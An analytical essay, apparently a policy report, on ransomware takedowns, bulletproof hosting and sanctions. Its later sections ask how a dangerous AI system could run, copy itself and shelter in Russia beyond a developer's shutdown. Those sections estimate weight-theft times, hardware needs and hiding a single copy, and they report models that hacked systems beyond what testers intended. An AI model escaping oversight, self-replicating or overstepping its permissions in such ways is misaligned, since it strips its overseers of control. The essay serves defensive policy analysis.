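The GameOver Zeus takedown probably lasted longer than the Trickbot one because it broke every route by which the infected computers could receive orders, including the fallback. The Trickbot team mainly took away servers, and the gang still had its programmers and could rent more servers. However, Microsoft said it acted partly to prevent ransomware from disrupting the US election on 3 November, and hampering Trickbot for a few weeks could be enough for that. No such attack seriously disrupted the vote, although nobody knows whether the gang would have tried one.

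### LockBit's loss of trust

In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, working with the FBI and other agencies, announced that it had broken into LockBit's systems. Infiltration like this lets police watch a gang from the inside, copy its records and choose when to reveal themselves. The agencies shut down 34 servers in Europe, the United States and Australia, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and recovered about 1,000 decryption keys. The FBI later said it had more than 7,000 keys.

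Police also kept LockBit's leak site running and used it to publish information about the gang, with the same kind of countdown timers that LockBit had used to frighten victims. They revealed that LockBit had kept the data of victims who had paid to have it deleted. Affiliates who logged in saw a message addressing them by nickname. In May police named the gang's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned him, which made it legally risky for victims in those countries to pay LockBit.

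LockBit had new servers running within a week, but its business recovered much more slowly. The National Crime Agency counted 194 affiliates before the operation and 69 active ones by May, and said LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. The agency was judging its own work, but Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, also found that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024. LockBit released a new version of its malware in September 2025 and began listing victims in larger numbers again, but by then many affiliates had moved to other gangs.

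An affiliate who loses a server can rent another in an hour, but he can't easily find out whether police know his real name or also control the gang's new site. This kind of pressure affects criminals in Russia even though police can't reach them there, and it seems to have suppressed LockBit for well over a year. It had less effect on ransomware as a whole, because the affiliates kept their skills and had other gangs to join.

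### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame, which Europol has coordinated since 2024, mostly targets programs that criminals use in the earlier stages of an attack, to get their first access to a computer or steal passwords from it. If police shut one down, every gang that buys access from its operators has to find another supplier.

| Announced | Main targets | Servers taken down or disrupted | Domain names |
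|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee, Trickbot | More than 100 | More than 2,000 |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Qakbot, DanaBot, Trickbot and others | About 300 | 650 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | More than 1,025 | 20 |

The server counts have grown roughly tenfold, but they are a better measure of police effort than of harm prevented. Police targeted Bumblebee in both May 2024 and May 2025, yet two months after the second action, criminals used it to start the Akira attack that The DFIR Report described.

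Customers also switch products when one is disrupted. Police and Microsoft disrupted Lumma, a leading password stealer, in May 2025, and a rival called Vidar filled part of the gap, according to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026). Criminals still have to spend time and money on switching, and the new product may be worse. But nobody has published a good estimate of how many attacks the disruption prevented.

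In May 2026, a European operation took down the website and other infrastructure of 1VPNS, a service that ransomware groups used, according to the U.S. Treasury. Intel 471 reports that in June the FBI announced Operation Riptide, a 60-day effort against the hosting, communications and payment services that criminals share. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November American authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized domain names used in the attacks. If those servers mostly hosted hijacked websites, cleaning them was better than seizing them, since the owners were victims too.

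### Sanctions and Aeza's change of name

Sanctions freeze a company's assets in the sanctioning country and forbid people there to do business with it. They don't shut down its servers directly, but governments hope its suppliers will leave. In 2025 the United States and its allies sanctioned three Russian hosting companies: Zservers in February, Aeza in July and Media Land in November. Aeza and Media Land are the better tests of sanctions, because Dutch police seized Zservers' machines the week it was sanctioned, which makes the effect of the sanctions alone hard to judge.

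Aeza responded in less than three weeks. On 20 July 2025, the threat-intelligence company Silent Push saw address ranges move from one of Aeza's two autonomous systems to a new one belonging to Hypercore, the British front company. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore four months later, on 19 November. They also sanctioned Maksim Makarov, who had become Aeza's director while its founders were in jail in Moscow, according to SecurityWeek's *US and Allies Sanction Russian Bulletproof Hosting Service Providers*.

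Aeza still needed an upstream provider to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* describes criticism of aurologic, a German upstream provider, for continuing to connect Aeza after the American and British sanctions. The EU had not sanctioned Aeza at the time, so a German company could keep it as a customer without breaking EU sanctions. When Vejnbender asked the European Commission in late 2025 whether it planned to sanction Aeza, the Commission declined to comment.

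In autumn 2026 Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that investigates online disinformation, published *Sanctioned, Still Connected*, a study of what remained of Aeza. The findings given here come from a summary by the Russian news site SecurityLab. Aeza's main network had about 6,400 internet addresses at the end of 2022. By September 2026 Aeza International and a linked company, NetCrafters, were using more than 137,000, in 536 ranges. Eleven legal entities accounted for over two-thirds of the address space. Some ranges had passed through Smart Digital Ideas, the Serbian company, and some had later gone to Hypercore. The carriers kept serving the same infrastructure under its new owners.

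The study is strong evidence that sanctions on named companies did not break up the network behind them, but its figures don't prove that the sanctions backfired. Some of the growth came before July 2025, and Qurium doesn't claim that criminals use all the addresses or that attacks increased. A hoster under sanctions might also collect spare addresses as insurance.

Media Land's case supports the same conclusion. Sanctions on the company had been in force for five months before Volosovik's service faltered, and his house arrest in Moscow was the more likely cause. Former associates were ready to take his customers. Intel 471 found that "reming", who had allegedly resold Volosovik's service, launched a replacement after the outage, charging $80 for one domain name. Of the customer domains that left Volosovik's known infrastructure, 84 went to Cloudflare, more than to any other company. Those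 customers' choice of a legitimate company that might detect them, rather than another underground hoster, suggests that the disruption had shaken their confidence.

Sanctions may work better as preparation for other measures. The Dutch case over Stark's servers was possible because the EU had already sanctioned Stark. But if governments need four months to sanction a front company that a hoster can set up in days, the hoster will usually be ahead.

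### Should the address registry intervene?

RIPE NCC recorded the changes of ownership that kept both Stark and Aeza online. It is an obvious target for pressure because it is subject to EU law and registers the IP addresses of nearly every network in Russia.

RIPE NCC takes only modest action under sanctions. CircleID's *RIPE NCC Freezes Internet Number Resources Under EU Sanctions* explains that an organisation whose registrations are frozen can't obtain more addresses or transfer the ones it has, but can keep using them. The registry doesn't cancel the registration or end the membership because of the sanctions, and a freeze doesn't affect which routes other networks accept. RIPE NCC had 53 confirmed cases on 1 October 2026. Frozen and on-hold registrations together covered 82 autonomous systems and about 4.85 million IPv4 addresses, the older and scarcer kind. EU sanctions also cover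 banks and state companies, so most of these addresses may have nothing to do with cybercrime.

A freeze could still be useful because it blocks the transfers that sanctioned hosters rely on, but it has to happen before they move their addresses. Stark's owners moved most of their Russian IP addresses five weeks before the EU imposed sanctions. RIPE NCC applies EU sanctions but not American ones, so it had no reason to freeze Aeza's addresses when the US sanctioned the company in July 2025.

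In February 2022, days after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked the address registry RIPE NCC to withdraw its Russian members' addresses, and asked ICANN, the American organisation that coordinates domain names, to revoke .ru. Both refused. RIPE NCC's board said that political disputes and wars should not affect people's means of communication.

The practical case for neutrality is that the registry works only because network operators everywhere trust its records. If it cancelled registrations to punish a country, that country and its allies could set up their own registry. Two networks might then claim the same addresses, and traffic for one could end up at the other. Cancelling a registration also might not disconnect the target. Many carriers check the registry's records before they accept a route, but Russian carriers could ignore the change, and so could any foreign carriers willing to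 keep the target as a customer.

Critics reply that the present arrangement also helps one side, because a registry that records each transfer to a new front company and asks little about who is behind it makes evasion easy. Registration data can be badly misleading. Spamhaus found that the number of botnet control servers apparently located in the Seychelles rose from 167 in the first half of 2025 to 647 in the second, and attributed the surge to rogue hosting providers that had registered shell companies there.

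RIPE NCC could do more about this without taking sides in a war. Its rules already let it close the accounts of members who submit false information, and it could check new companies more thoroughly before approving transfers to them. In 2011, Dutch police took a more direct approach by ordering it to lock four address blocks linked to a malware case. RIPE NCC complied, then decided that the order had no proper legal basis, lifted the lock and sued the Dutch state. The case never settled whether the order had a legal basis.

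Upstream providers are better placed than the registry to take a server offline the same day, because they control its traffic and can stop it in minutes. They are also free to choose their customers, while a registry that serves a whole region is not. But asking questions about a bad customer loses them money, so they may have little reason to act until a court order or sanctions require them to.

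### Virtualine and the value of customer records

The FBI seized the domain of the hoster Virtualine in October 2026. TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company that follows dozens of bulletproof hosters, found that Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the criminal money traced to them that year, more than any other hoster (Kapko 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*). The ransomware gangs Qilin, INC, DragonForce, The Gentlemen and Coinbase Cartel had all paid Virtualine.

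Ransomware nevertheless made up only about 5% of the direct payments to Virtualine that TRM could trace. A Russian drug market accounted for nearly 44% and a sexual extortion scheme for nearly 17%. Hosting costs a ransomware gang very little compared with a ransom, so a hosting company can serve several gangs and still earn most of its income elsewhere. Losing its ransomware customers would not have bankrupted Virtualine.

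The seizure took only Virtualine's web address, not its servers. Martin notes that the US Department of Justice announced no charges and did not name the people behind Virtualine.

A Dutch operation on the same day may have gone further. Police took about 50 servers from a data centre in the province of Limburg and said they had obtained information on more than 3,000 customers of an unnamed bulletproof hoster (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime*). Dutch authorities helped the FBI with the Virtualine case, but nobody had confirmed that the two hosters were the same. If they were, the customer records could matter more than the domain or the servers, because police can use the records in every country where a customer lives.

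### Have ransom payments fallen?

The best available test of whether all this reduces harm is how much victims pay. Chainalysis estimates the total each year from the cryptocurrency wallets it can connect to ransomware gangs:

| Year | Estimated ransom payments |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million |
| 2022 | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million |

The 2025 figure, published in early 2026, is about a third below the 2023 peak. The 8% decline from 2024 may not be real, because Chainalysis raises its estimates as it identifies more wallets. It raised the 2024 total from about $814 million to $892 million, and a similar revision for 2025 would turn the decline into a slight rise.

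The timing partly supports the view that takedowns helped. Payments in the first half of 2024 were slightly higher than a year earlier, then dropped sharply. LockBit was losing affiliates by then, and another large gang, BlackCat, had shut down in March after apparently cheating an affiliate out of his share of a $22 million ransom. But payments fell even more steeply in 2022, before any operation as public as the one against LockBit, then reached a record in 2023. One explanation for the 2022 fall is that the war divided Russian and Ukrainian criminals and made victims afraid of breaking sanctions. The FBI had also secretly been inside the network of a gang called Hive since July 2022 and was giving its victims free decryption keys. Because the totals swing so widely, two years of lower payments are weak evidence of a lasting change.

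Victims have also become less willing to pay. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs, says about 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 and about a quarter in late 2024. Better backups can explain much of the decline, and so can the discovery that LockBit kept data it had promised to delete.

Payments are an incomplete measure of harm, because a hospital that refuses to pay may still lose its computers for weeks. According to Chainalysis, the number of victims listed on leak sites rose by about half in 2025, while payments stayed level or fell. The gangs may be exaggerating the number of victims, or attacking smaller organisations that pay less. Disruption seems to have helped make ransomware less profitable per attack, but these figures don't indicate that it has made attacks rarer.

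### Machines in Russia on Russian networks

None of these operations seized a machine in Russia. Arrests in Moscow interrupted Aeza and Volosovik more directly than anything done abroad, but Russian authorities chose to make those arrests.

Many servers remain out of other countries' reach. Hunt.io counted 1,252 active command-and-control servers at 165 Russian providers between 1 January and 1 April 2026, according to VPNCentral's *1,250+ C2 servers mapped across Russian hosting providers in new Hunt.io analysis*. Some of those providers may rent machines abroad, so the number in Russia is probably lower, but it is still comparable to the 1,025 servers in the largest round of Operation Endgame.

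Even if foreign police can't seize these machines, foreign carriers could in theory stop carrying all Russian traffic. In March 2022, two large American carriers, Cogent and Lumen, stopped serving customers in Russia. Cogent said it was worried that its network would be used for cyberattacks. Russian traffic moved to other carriers, and the country stayed online. Ransomware payments reached their record high in 2023.

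Cutting Russia off from the internet completely would require carriers in every country with a link to Russia to agree, including China and Kazakhstan, which have no evident reason to do so. Criminals could probably keep working over a single remaining link, even one too slow for ordinary Russians to watch a video. Many of their servers are outside Russia, and sending commands to them takes very little capacity.

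Most of the harm would fall on ordinary Russians. The nearest evidence comes from sanctions on telecoms equipment. *The Impact and Limits of Sanctions on Russia's Telecoms Industry* (2024), from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), reports that Russian operators got round the restrictions by importing Western equipment through intermediaries and buying from Asia. DGAP expected the existing network to keep the economy running normally for at least another decade. But prices rose, and operators cut plans to build networks in remote regions.

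The Russian government might even welcome a wider cut. It has spent years building what it calls a "sovereign" internet that it can control and run separately from the rest of the world, and it blocks independent news sites. DGAP argues that the government worries more about uncensored information than about equipment shortages, and recommends that the EU support tools for getting around censorship. Those tools need a connection to the outside world. The United States seems to have recognized in 2022 that isolating Russians could help their government censor information, since it exempted equipment and services for ordinary messaging from its export controls a month after imposing them.

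Blocking individual networks is more practical. According to SecurityWeek, CISA and its partners recommend that internet providers keep lists of the autonomous systems and addresses that bulletproof hosters use, review them regularly, filter the traffic and tell customers about the filters. In March 2022 a group of internet engineers and politicians proposed a similar shared list for wartime, covering military and propaganda networks that carriers could choose to block while leaving civilians connected.

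A hoster can evade a narrow filter by obtaining a new network number within days. Intel 471 advises against blocking a whole provider merely because criminals use it, since many providers also have honest customers. That objection is weaker for a site like Media Land's data centre at Kirishi, if most of its customers are criminals. But a filter protects only the networks that adopt it, and criminals can relay their traffic through a server somewhere else. A filtered machine also keeps its power and its connection inside Russia, so it could still do anything that doesn't require reaching a foreign network.

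## How would a dangerous AI system's servers differ from a ransomware gang's?

A ransomware gang's control server is nearly useless without a link to foreign networks, because it mainly passes on instructions and collects stolen files. The heavy computation, including the encryption, happens on the victims' own processors, so the gang only needs to rent part of an ordinary machine. At MaxiDed, renting one that allowed abuse cost a median of $35 a month.

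A large AI model does its heavy computation on the server. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the server reads billions of the model's weights from memory and does arithmetic with them. Ordinary memory is slow at this, so operators load the weights into the faster memory of accelerator chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so operators split them across several.

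Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 122 billion weights but uses only about 10 billion at a time. A model like this can run without accelerators on an ordinary server with enough memory, at perhaps a few words a second. That might be fast enough to write ransom notes, but not to run hundreds of tasks at once.

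### One copy and ten thousand

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would have 1 terabyte of weights. A connection that carries 1 gigabit per second would copy them in about 2.2 hours. The weights would be about 13 times as much data as the Akira intruders stole in July 2025, but those intruders were in the network for about 44 hours before they locked the files, long enough to copy the model 19 times at that speed.

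Developers can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. At 1 megabit per second, the same copy would take about 93 days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting this rate.

The thief also needs chips to run the model. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 12.5 H100s. The model needs extra memory for the text it is working on, and the chips usually come in servers of eight, so one copy needs about two servers. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) puts the peak draw of one such server at 10.2 kilowatts and cites a global average for data centers of 1.41 watts used for every watt that reaches the computers. On those figures, one copy needs about 29 kilowatts, roughly the average use of two dozen American homes.

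*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) gives a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s. The table applies the same per-chip rate to both cases, although nobody could rent 160,000 chips at that rate.

| | One copy | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 16 | 160,000 |
| Power for the servers | 20 kilowatts | 204 megawatts |
| Power for the whole site | 29 kilowatts | 288 megawatts |
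| Rent per month | $29,000–47,000 | $290–470 million |

Newer chips or lower precision would reduce these numbers. Huawei's 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory (Tom's Hardware, *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*), so eight of them could hold the model. Storing each parameter in half a byte would let the model fit on a single server of eight H100s, with some loss of accuracy.

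Ten thousand AI agents would also need far fewer than ten thousand copies of the model, because one copy can work on many tasks at once. If each copy served 50 agents, 200 copies would be enough, and they would need 3,200 H100s and about 4 megawatts before cooling. The figure of 50 is only a guess, because the real number depends on how much text each agent has to keep in memory.

### The two compared

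| Feature | Ransomware control server | Trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Part of one ordinary processor | About 16 H100s per copy |
| Power | A small share of one machine's | About 20 kilowatts per copy, before cooling |
| Cost | Tens of dollars a month | Tens of thousands of dollars a month |
| Visibility | Easy to find over the network, hard to find physically | One copy is hard to find either way; thousands need a large site |
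| Connection | Useless without one | Keeps computing without one, but can't reach foreign targets |
| Copying | Quick, and almost any host will do | Takes hours, and the new site needs suitable chips |
| People | Developers, affiliates and negotiators | Someone to supply power and repairs, but perhaps nobody giving orders |

Researchers can trace a control server from the malware that contacts it, but a model that exchanges encrypted traffic with only a few machines leaves no such trail. One copy would also be hard to spot physically, because it could run on two servers, which fit in one cabinet of an ordinary data centre.

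A site that draws 288 megawatts is much harder to hide than a ransomware gang's servers. It needs a large grid connection and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to the technology group Yandex and to Sberbank, the state-owned bank that leads Russia's AI work. The sites had about 11% of the country's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). So a foreign state can locate large sites in Russia, although these belonged to two of the country's best-known companies, and a secret operator would take more care to hide its site.

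Even the drones left most of the data intact. Yandex said it had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest. Someone who kept a copy of a model's weights in another building could probably recover from the loss of a data centre if they could find more chips.

Slowing a country's internet connection would not do much to contain a model, because text takes up little capacity. Ten thousand agents writing 100 tokens a second each, at about four characters a token, would produce 4 megabytes a second, which a good home broadband line can carry. Moving the model's weights takes far more capacity, so a slow connection would do more to stop the model from spreading than from sending instructions.

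The other big difference is the people involved. Police hurt LockBit most by making its affiliates distrust it, and they have caught several Russian suspects who travelled abroad. An AI system acting alone has no affiliates and can't be arrested while travelling, but it still depends on people to pay for electricity and replace broken parts. If a gang operates the system, police can also go after the gang's members.

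### When the weights are in Russia

Other countries' options depend on where the model runs. The weights may be in the host state, or an agent there may call a model hosted in another country. The system could also be a smaller model with openly published weights, running on rented machines anywhere. Only the first arrangement needs a lot of computing capacity in the host state, and in that case the local authorities and the operator control the power and the machines.

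There is no reliable public count of Russia's AI chips. *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report republished by AsiaOne, says that Russia makes no advanced chips, that it built its AI supercomputers before the war in Ukraine, and that information about companies' data centres is confidential. The best figure for a single company is in Dobrynin's *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (2025). An expert with inside knowledge of Sberbank told him that it had acquired around 9,000 GPUs since February 2022, though nobody has confirmed this. By comparison, Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 GPUs in 2024.

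Russia's imports of AI chips also appear to have fallen. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites estimates by the company Kodik that the number of GPU servers reaching Russia through parallel imports (sales the manufacturer has not authorised) fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, while delivery times grew from two months to six. A Wall Street Journal analysis of trade data, which appears in To Vima's *Putin wanted AI supremacy*, found that Russia imported 84% fewer GPUs and other AI chips in 2024 than before the war, and that 92% of those imports came from China and Hong Kong. Customs data would miss many smuggled chips, though, and Miller writes in *In the global AI boom, Russia is conspicuously absent* that Russia has smuggled in thousands, including advanced GPUs, for its drones.

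If "thousands" of servers in 2024 means between 2,000 and 8,000, with up to eight chips in each, they would have added at most 16,000 to 64,000 chips. Sberbank's insider may also have counted some of them. A rough estimate for Russia is therefore 10,000 to 70,000 data-centre GPUs, many of them weaker than an H100. The research group Epoch AI put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Russia's share would be under half a percent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million.

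Even the top of that range is less than half of what 10,000 copies would need. But 9,000 H100s could run about 560 copies, or some 28,000 agents at 50 per copy. So Russia's chip shortage limits how large a dangerous system could grow there, but wouldn't prevent one from running there.

The practical obstacle is that Russia's chips already have owners who are using them. Someone using hundreds of them without permission would slow down Sberbank's or Yandex's services, and the engineers would presumably investigate. An operator with the owner's permission would not have that problem.

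The Russian state plans to expand the country's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. One exaflop, a billion billion calculations a second, equals about 1,000 H100s at the numerical precision usual in AI, or about 15,000 at the higher precision used in supercomputer rankings. Either way, the goal is modest by American standards. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May 2026 to ask about its most advanced chips, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive.

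Kazakhstan may offer an easier route. Freedom Holding, a financial group there, is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Vladimir Putin has signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. Reuters does not report that any Russian company will use Freedom's servers. If one did, the Kazakh government, which has kept up its relations with the West, would control the building and the power.

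### When the agent calls a model abroad

An AI agent is a program that gives a model a goal, carries out the steps the model proposes and reports the results. This program needs very little computing, so it could run on a cheap virtual server in St Petersburg while the model ran on thousands of chips in the United States. Even if Russia refused to shut down the server, the American provider could still end the attack by closing the agent's account.

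Criminals already work this way. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. He threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it. Anthropic banned his accounts. That November it described a larger operation, a spying campaign against about 30 targets by hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that its model had done 80–90% of the work. The company took ten days to map the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

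Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it has an interest in presenting its models as capable and its monitoring as effective. Still, the ten days are a useful figure, because finding the right account among millions of customers takes longer than closing it.

People chose the targets in both of those campaigns. In 2026, developers also disclosed cases in which models went further than anyone intended. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, mentions security incidents involving systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Meta's model hacked a third party's system over the internet after an outside testing company misconfigured the test.

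OpenAI's voluntary policy is to halt development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of risk. One sign of that level is the ability to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported in July that some experts think OpenAI may already have passed its own limits. In August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on a new model called Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks.

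As far as is known, the developers kept control of the models themselves and could stop them in all of these incidents. OpenAI has since said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, a 1-gigabit connection could carry less than half a percent of the trillion-parameter model.

Foreign governments can't send a halt order to a job on a machine in Russia. An upstream provider could cut the connection within minutes if it agreed to, but the model would keep running. OpenAI's system covers only jobs on OpenAI's own infrastructure, so it could not stop a stolen copy running elsewhere. American lawmakers are pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill, but it would not bind the owner of a Russian data centre.

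A customer who loses one account can also look for another or switch to a Chinese model. Russians already pay for ChatGPT through intermediaries or with bank cards from Kazakhstan, Armenia and the United Arab Emirates, To Vima reports. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that customers of MWS Cloud, a Russian platform, used Chinese models 11 times as much in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Several of the most popular Chinese models have open weights. If a Russian cloud company runs those weights on its own hardware, the Chinese developer can't cut off access.

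### When a smaller model runs on rented machines

A small open-weight model is the closest match to ransomware infrastructure. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B runs on two H100s, while two smaller versions, with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters, each run on a single A100. An A100 is an older Nvidia chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $730 to $1,460 a month, not far above the $600 that the Russian Business Network charged for a site in 2007. At one byte per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model would take under four minutes to copy over a 1-gigabit connection.

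The paper considers AI agents that spread by copying themselves, either because a person released them or on their own initiative. It says that frontier agents have already attempted this in controlled tests, and warns that there would be "no single off switch" for agents that had left their original machines and begun to replicate. That is true of the whole population of copies, but each copy still runs on a chip that somebody owns. The owner can shut it down after noticing a strange bill or receiving a complaint, just as MaxiDed's suppliers could. This would contain the agents only if owners noticed faster than the copies spread, and the ransomware record is not encouraging, since most of MaxiDed's servers stayed up until their leases ended.

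An attacker who rents a single chip is also limited to smaller models, which are less capable than the best ones. That gap may matter less each year. Russian market participants told Meduza that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones.

It is unclear whether bulletproof hosters rent out AI chips. MaxiDed's records list ordinary dedicated and virtual servers, but they end in 2018, before there was much demand for other kinds. The public accusations against Media Land, Zservers and Aeza concern ransomware, malware, phishing and illegal markets, none of which needs AI chips. This is weak evidence that the hosters don't rent them out, because investigators have had little reason to check.

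Cost is a better reason to doubt that many bulletproof hosters own such servers. Freedom Holding expects to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on its 300 servers, or more than $600,000 each, though the sum may cover more than the servers. MaxiDed's profit in its best two years combined was less than that. A hoster that survives by treating machines as disposable could not afford to lose many at that price. Media Land may have had more money, but the gangs it hosted had no obvious use for such hardware.

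A reseller could rent GPU servers from a legitimate cloud company and rent them out to its own customers, as MaxiDed did with ordinary servers, without having to buy any. AI chips are scarce in Russia, so the reseller would probably find it easier to rent the servers abroad, where a court could order the supplier to switch them off.

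## Would a non-cooperating state shelter a dangerous AI system?

No government has publicly faced a request to switch off an AI system that its developer could no longer stop. Any forecast has to draw on how Russia has treated hackers, how it behaved in other emergencies and what its officials have said about AI. The host government's response would depend heavily on whether it believed the system was really out of control.

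### Reasons to shelter it

A host state suffers little when the operations it shelters harm foreigners. Russia has put up with two decades of indictments and complaints over cybercrime, and the victims have no vote there. Western governments have also used up much of their leverage by sanctioning Russia over Ukraine, so a few more sanctions would make little difference.

Russia might also find the system useful. In November 2026 Putin said that Russia would try to spread AI to all areas of the economy and people's lives, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). A stolen American model would give Russia something it can't buy. An intelligence service that wanted the documents on Bogachev's botnet would presumably also want a model that can find flaws in software. Its officers might think they could control a system that its developer had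 lost control of.

A foreign request could also look like a pretext. The Russian state loses nothing by switching off a gang's rented server, but shutting down a data centre would mean giving up scarce chips in wartime because of a rival's claim. The rival might be unable to prove that claim without revealing how its spies had found the system. In 2021, Russian investigators complained that the United States was holding back information about ransomware suspects.

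Local officials might protect the system in exchange for bribes, even if the national government would not protect it. An operator who could afford the chips could probably also afford to bribe an official. Running one copy of a trillion-parameter model would cost at most about $47,000 a month, and a former Russian investigator's bribery case involved $10 million in bitcoin.

### Reasons to switch it off

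Russian police can arrest ransomware gangs that break the rule against attacking Russians. An AI system acting alone could follow the same rule, perhaps for months, but officials would have nobody to punish if it stopped. They would also have no reliable way to check its intentions beforehand. This argument is weaker if a person still gives the system its goals, because the police can threaten that person.

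The Russian government, which already blocks independent news sites, would also have good reason to fear an AI system on its territory that nobody controlled.

The state could easily find and shut down a large site. The grid operator would know where the electricity was going, and the authorities could cut the power without proving a crime. Since 2025 they have repeatedly switched off mobile internet across whole regions, saying that this hampers Ukrainian drones, so they will accept a lot of disruption when they see a threat. A single copy of the AI system would be much harder to notice.

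The host state would have a stronger reason to shut the system down if it were visibly out of control. Before that point, the state would see a useful machine and an alarmed rival, and might think it sensible to wait. But the system might already have spread by the time the danger was obvious.

### NotPetya

In June 2017, attackers released the NotPetya malware through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular in Ukraine. NotPetya spread between computers without further instructions and destroyed data while displaying a fake ransom demand. It hit companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and the US government estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. It also hit Russian companies, including the state-controlled oil producer Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz.

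The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over it and other attacks. Russia denies responsibility. If the accusation is right, Russia released a self-spreading program that damaged Russian companies and has not publicly punished anyone for it.

That weakens the argument that a government will always act once its own people are hurt. But most of the damage happened within hours, so NotPetya can't show how long Russia would have tolerated harm that kept growing. The officers may have misjudged how far the program would spread. A government that kept an AI system because it expected the harm to stay abroad could make the same mistake.

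### The warning before Crocus City Hall

On 7 March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow warned that extremists planned to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts, within the next 48 hours. American officials also warned Russia privately. On 19 March Putin told the FSB's leaders that such Western statements were provocative and resembled "outright blackmail". Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue just outside Moscow. Islamic State claimed the attack.

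The Washington Post later reported that the Americans had named the hall as a possible target. Russian officials said the information had been too general to act on. Either way, Russia's president publicly dismissed an accurate warning about a threat to Russians. A warning about an AI system would probably sound less familiar and more self-serving.

Russia has acted on American warnings before. In December 2017 Putin called Donald Trump to thank him for CIA information that had helped the FSB stop an attack in St Petersburg, and he thanked Trump for a similar tip two years later. Relations were bad then but much worse by 2024. The earlier information also led to particular suspects, so its precision may have mattered as much as trust between the two governments.

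### Securing nuclear material

The most encouraging precedent for cooperation comes from nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American and Russian governments both feared that thieves or terrorists would obtain its nuclear material. Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress created in 1991, the United States paid to dismantle missiles and to fit nuclear stores with better fences, cameras and detectors. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia also sold the United States reactor fuel made from 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads.

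This cooperation lasted about two decades, although Russia kept American visitors out of some of its most sensitive sites. It continued through many quarrels but broke down after Russia annexed Crimea, and in late 2014 Russia ended most of the joint work on securing its nuclear material.

Russia had reasons to cooperate that might be missing in an AI emergency. It was poor in the 1990s and the United States was paying. It also kept a large nuclear arsenal, so much of the programme helped it guard things it wanted to keep. Russia might therefore agree to isolate an AI system even if it refused to delete it. But theft of a model's weights would be harder to detect than theft of uranium, which guards can weigh, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original untouched.

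### Four situations

Past arrests mostly followed harm to Russians or recent foreign action against the suspects. Applied to an AI system, that pattern suggests different responses in different situations:

| Situation | Nearest precedent | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| The system harms only foreigners | Most ransomware gangs; LeakBase | Denial or delay, perhaps with an arrest after public foreign action |
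| It harms the host too | The Lurk gang; "Vasya Grek" | A shutdown, if officials accept that the system is the cause |
| The state wants to keep it | Bogachev; Evil Corp | Denial, while officials try to control the system |
| The state does not know it is there | None close | A search, if the warning is precise enough |

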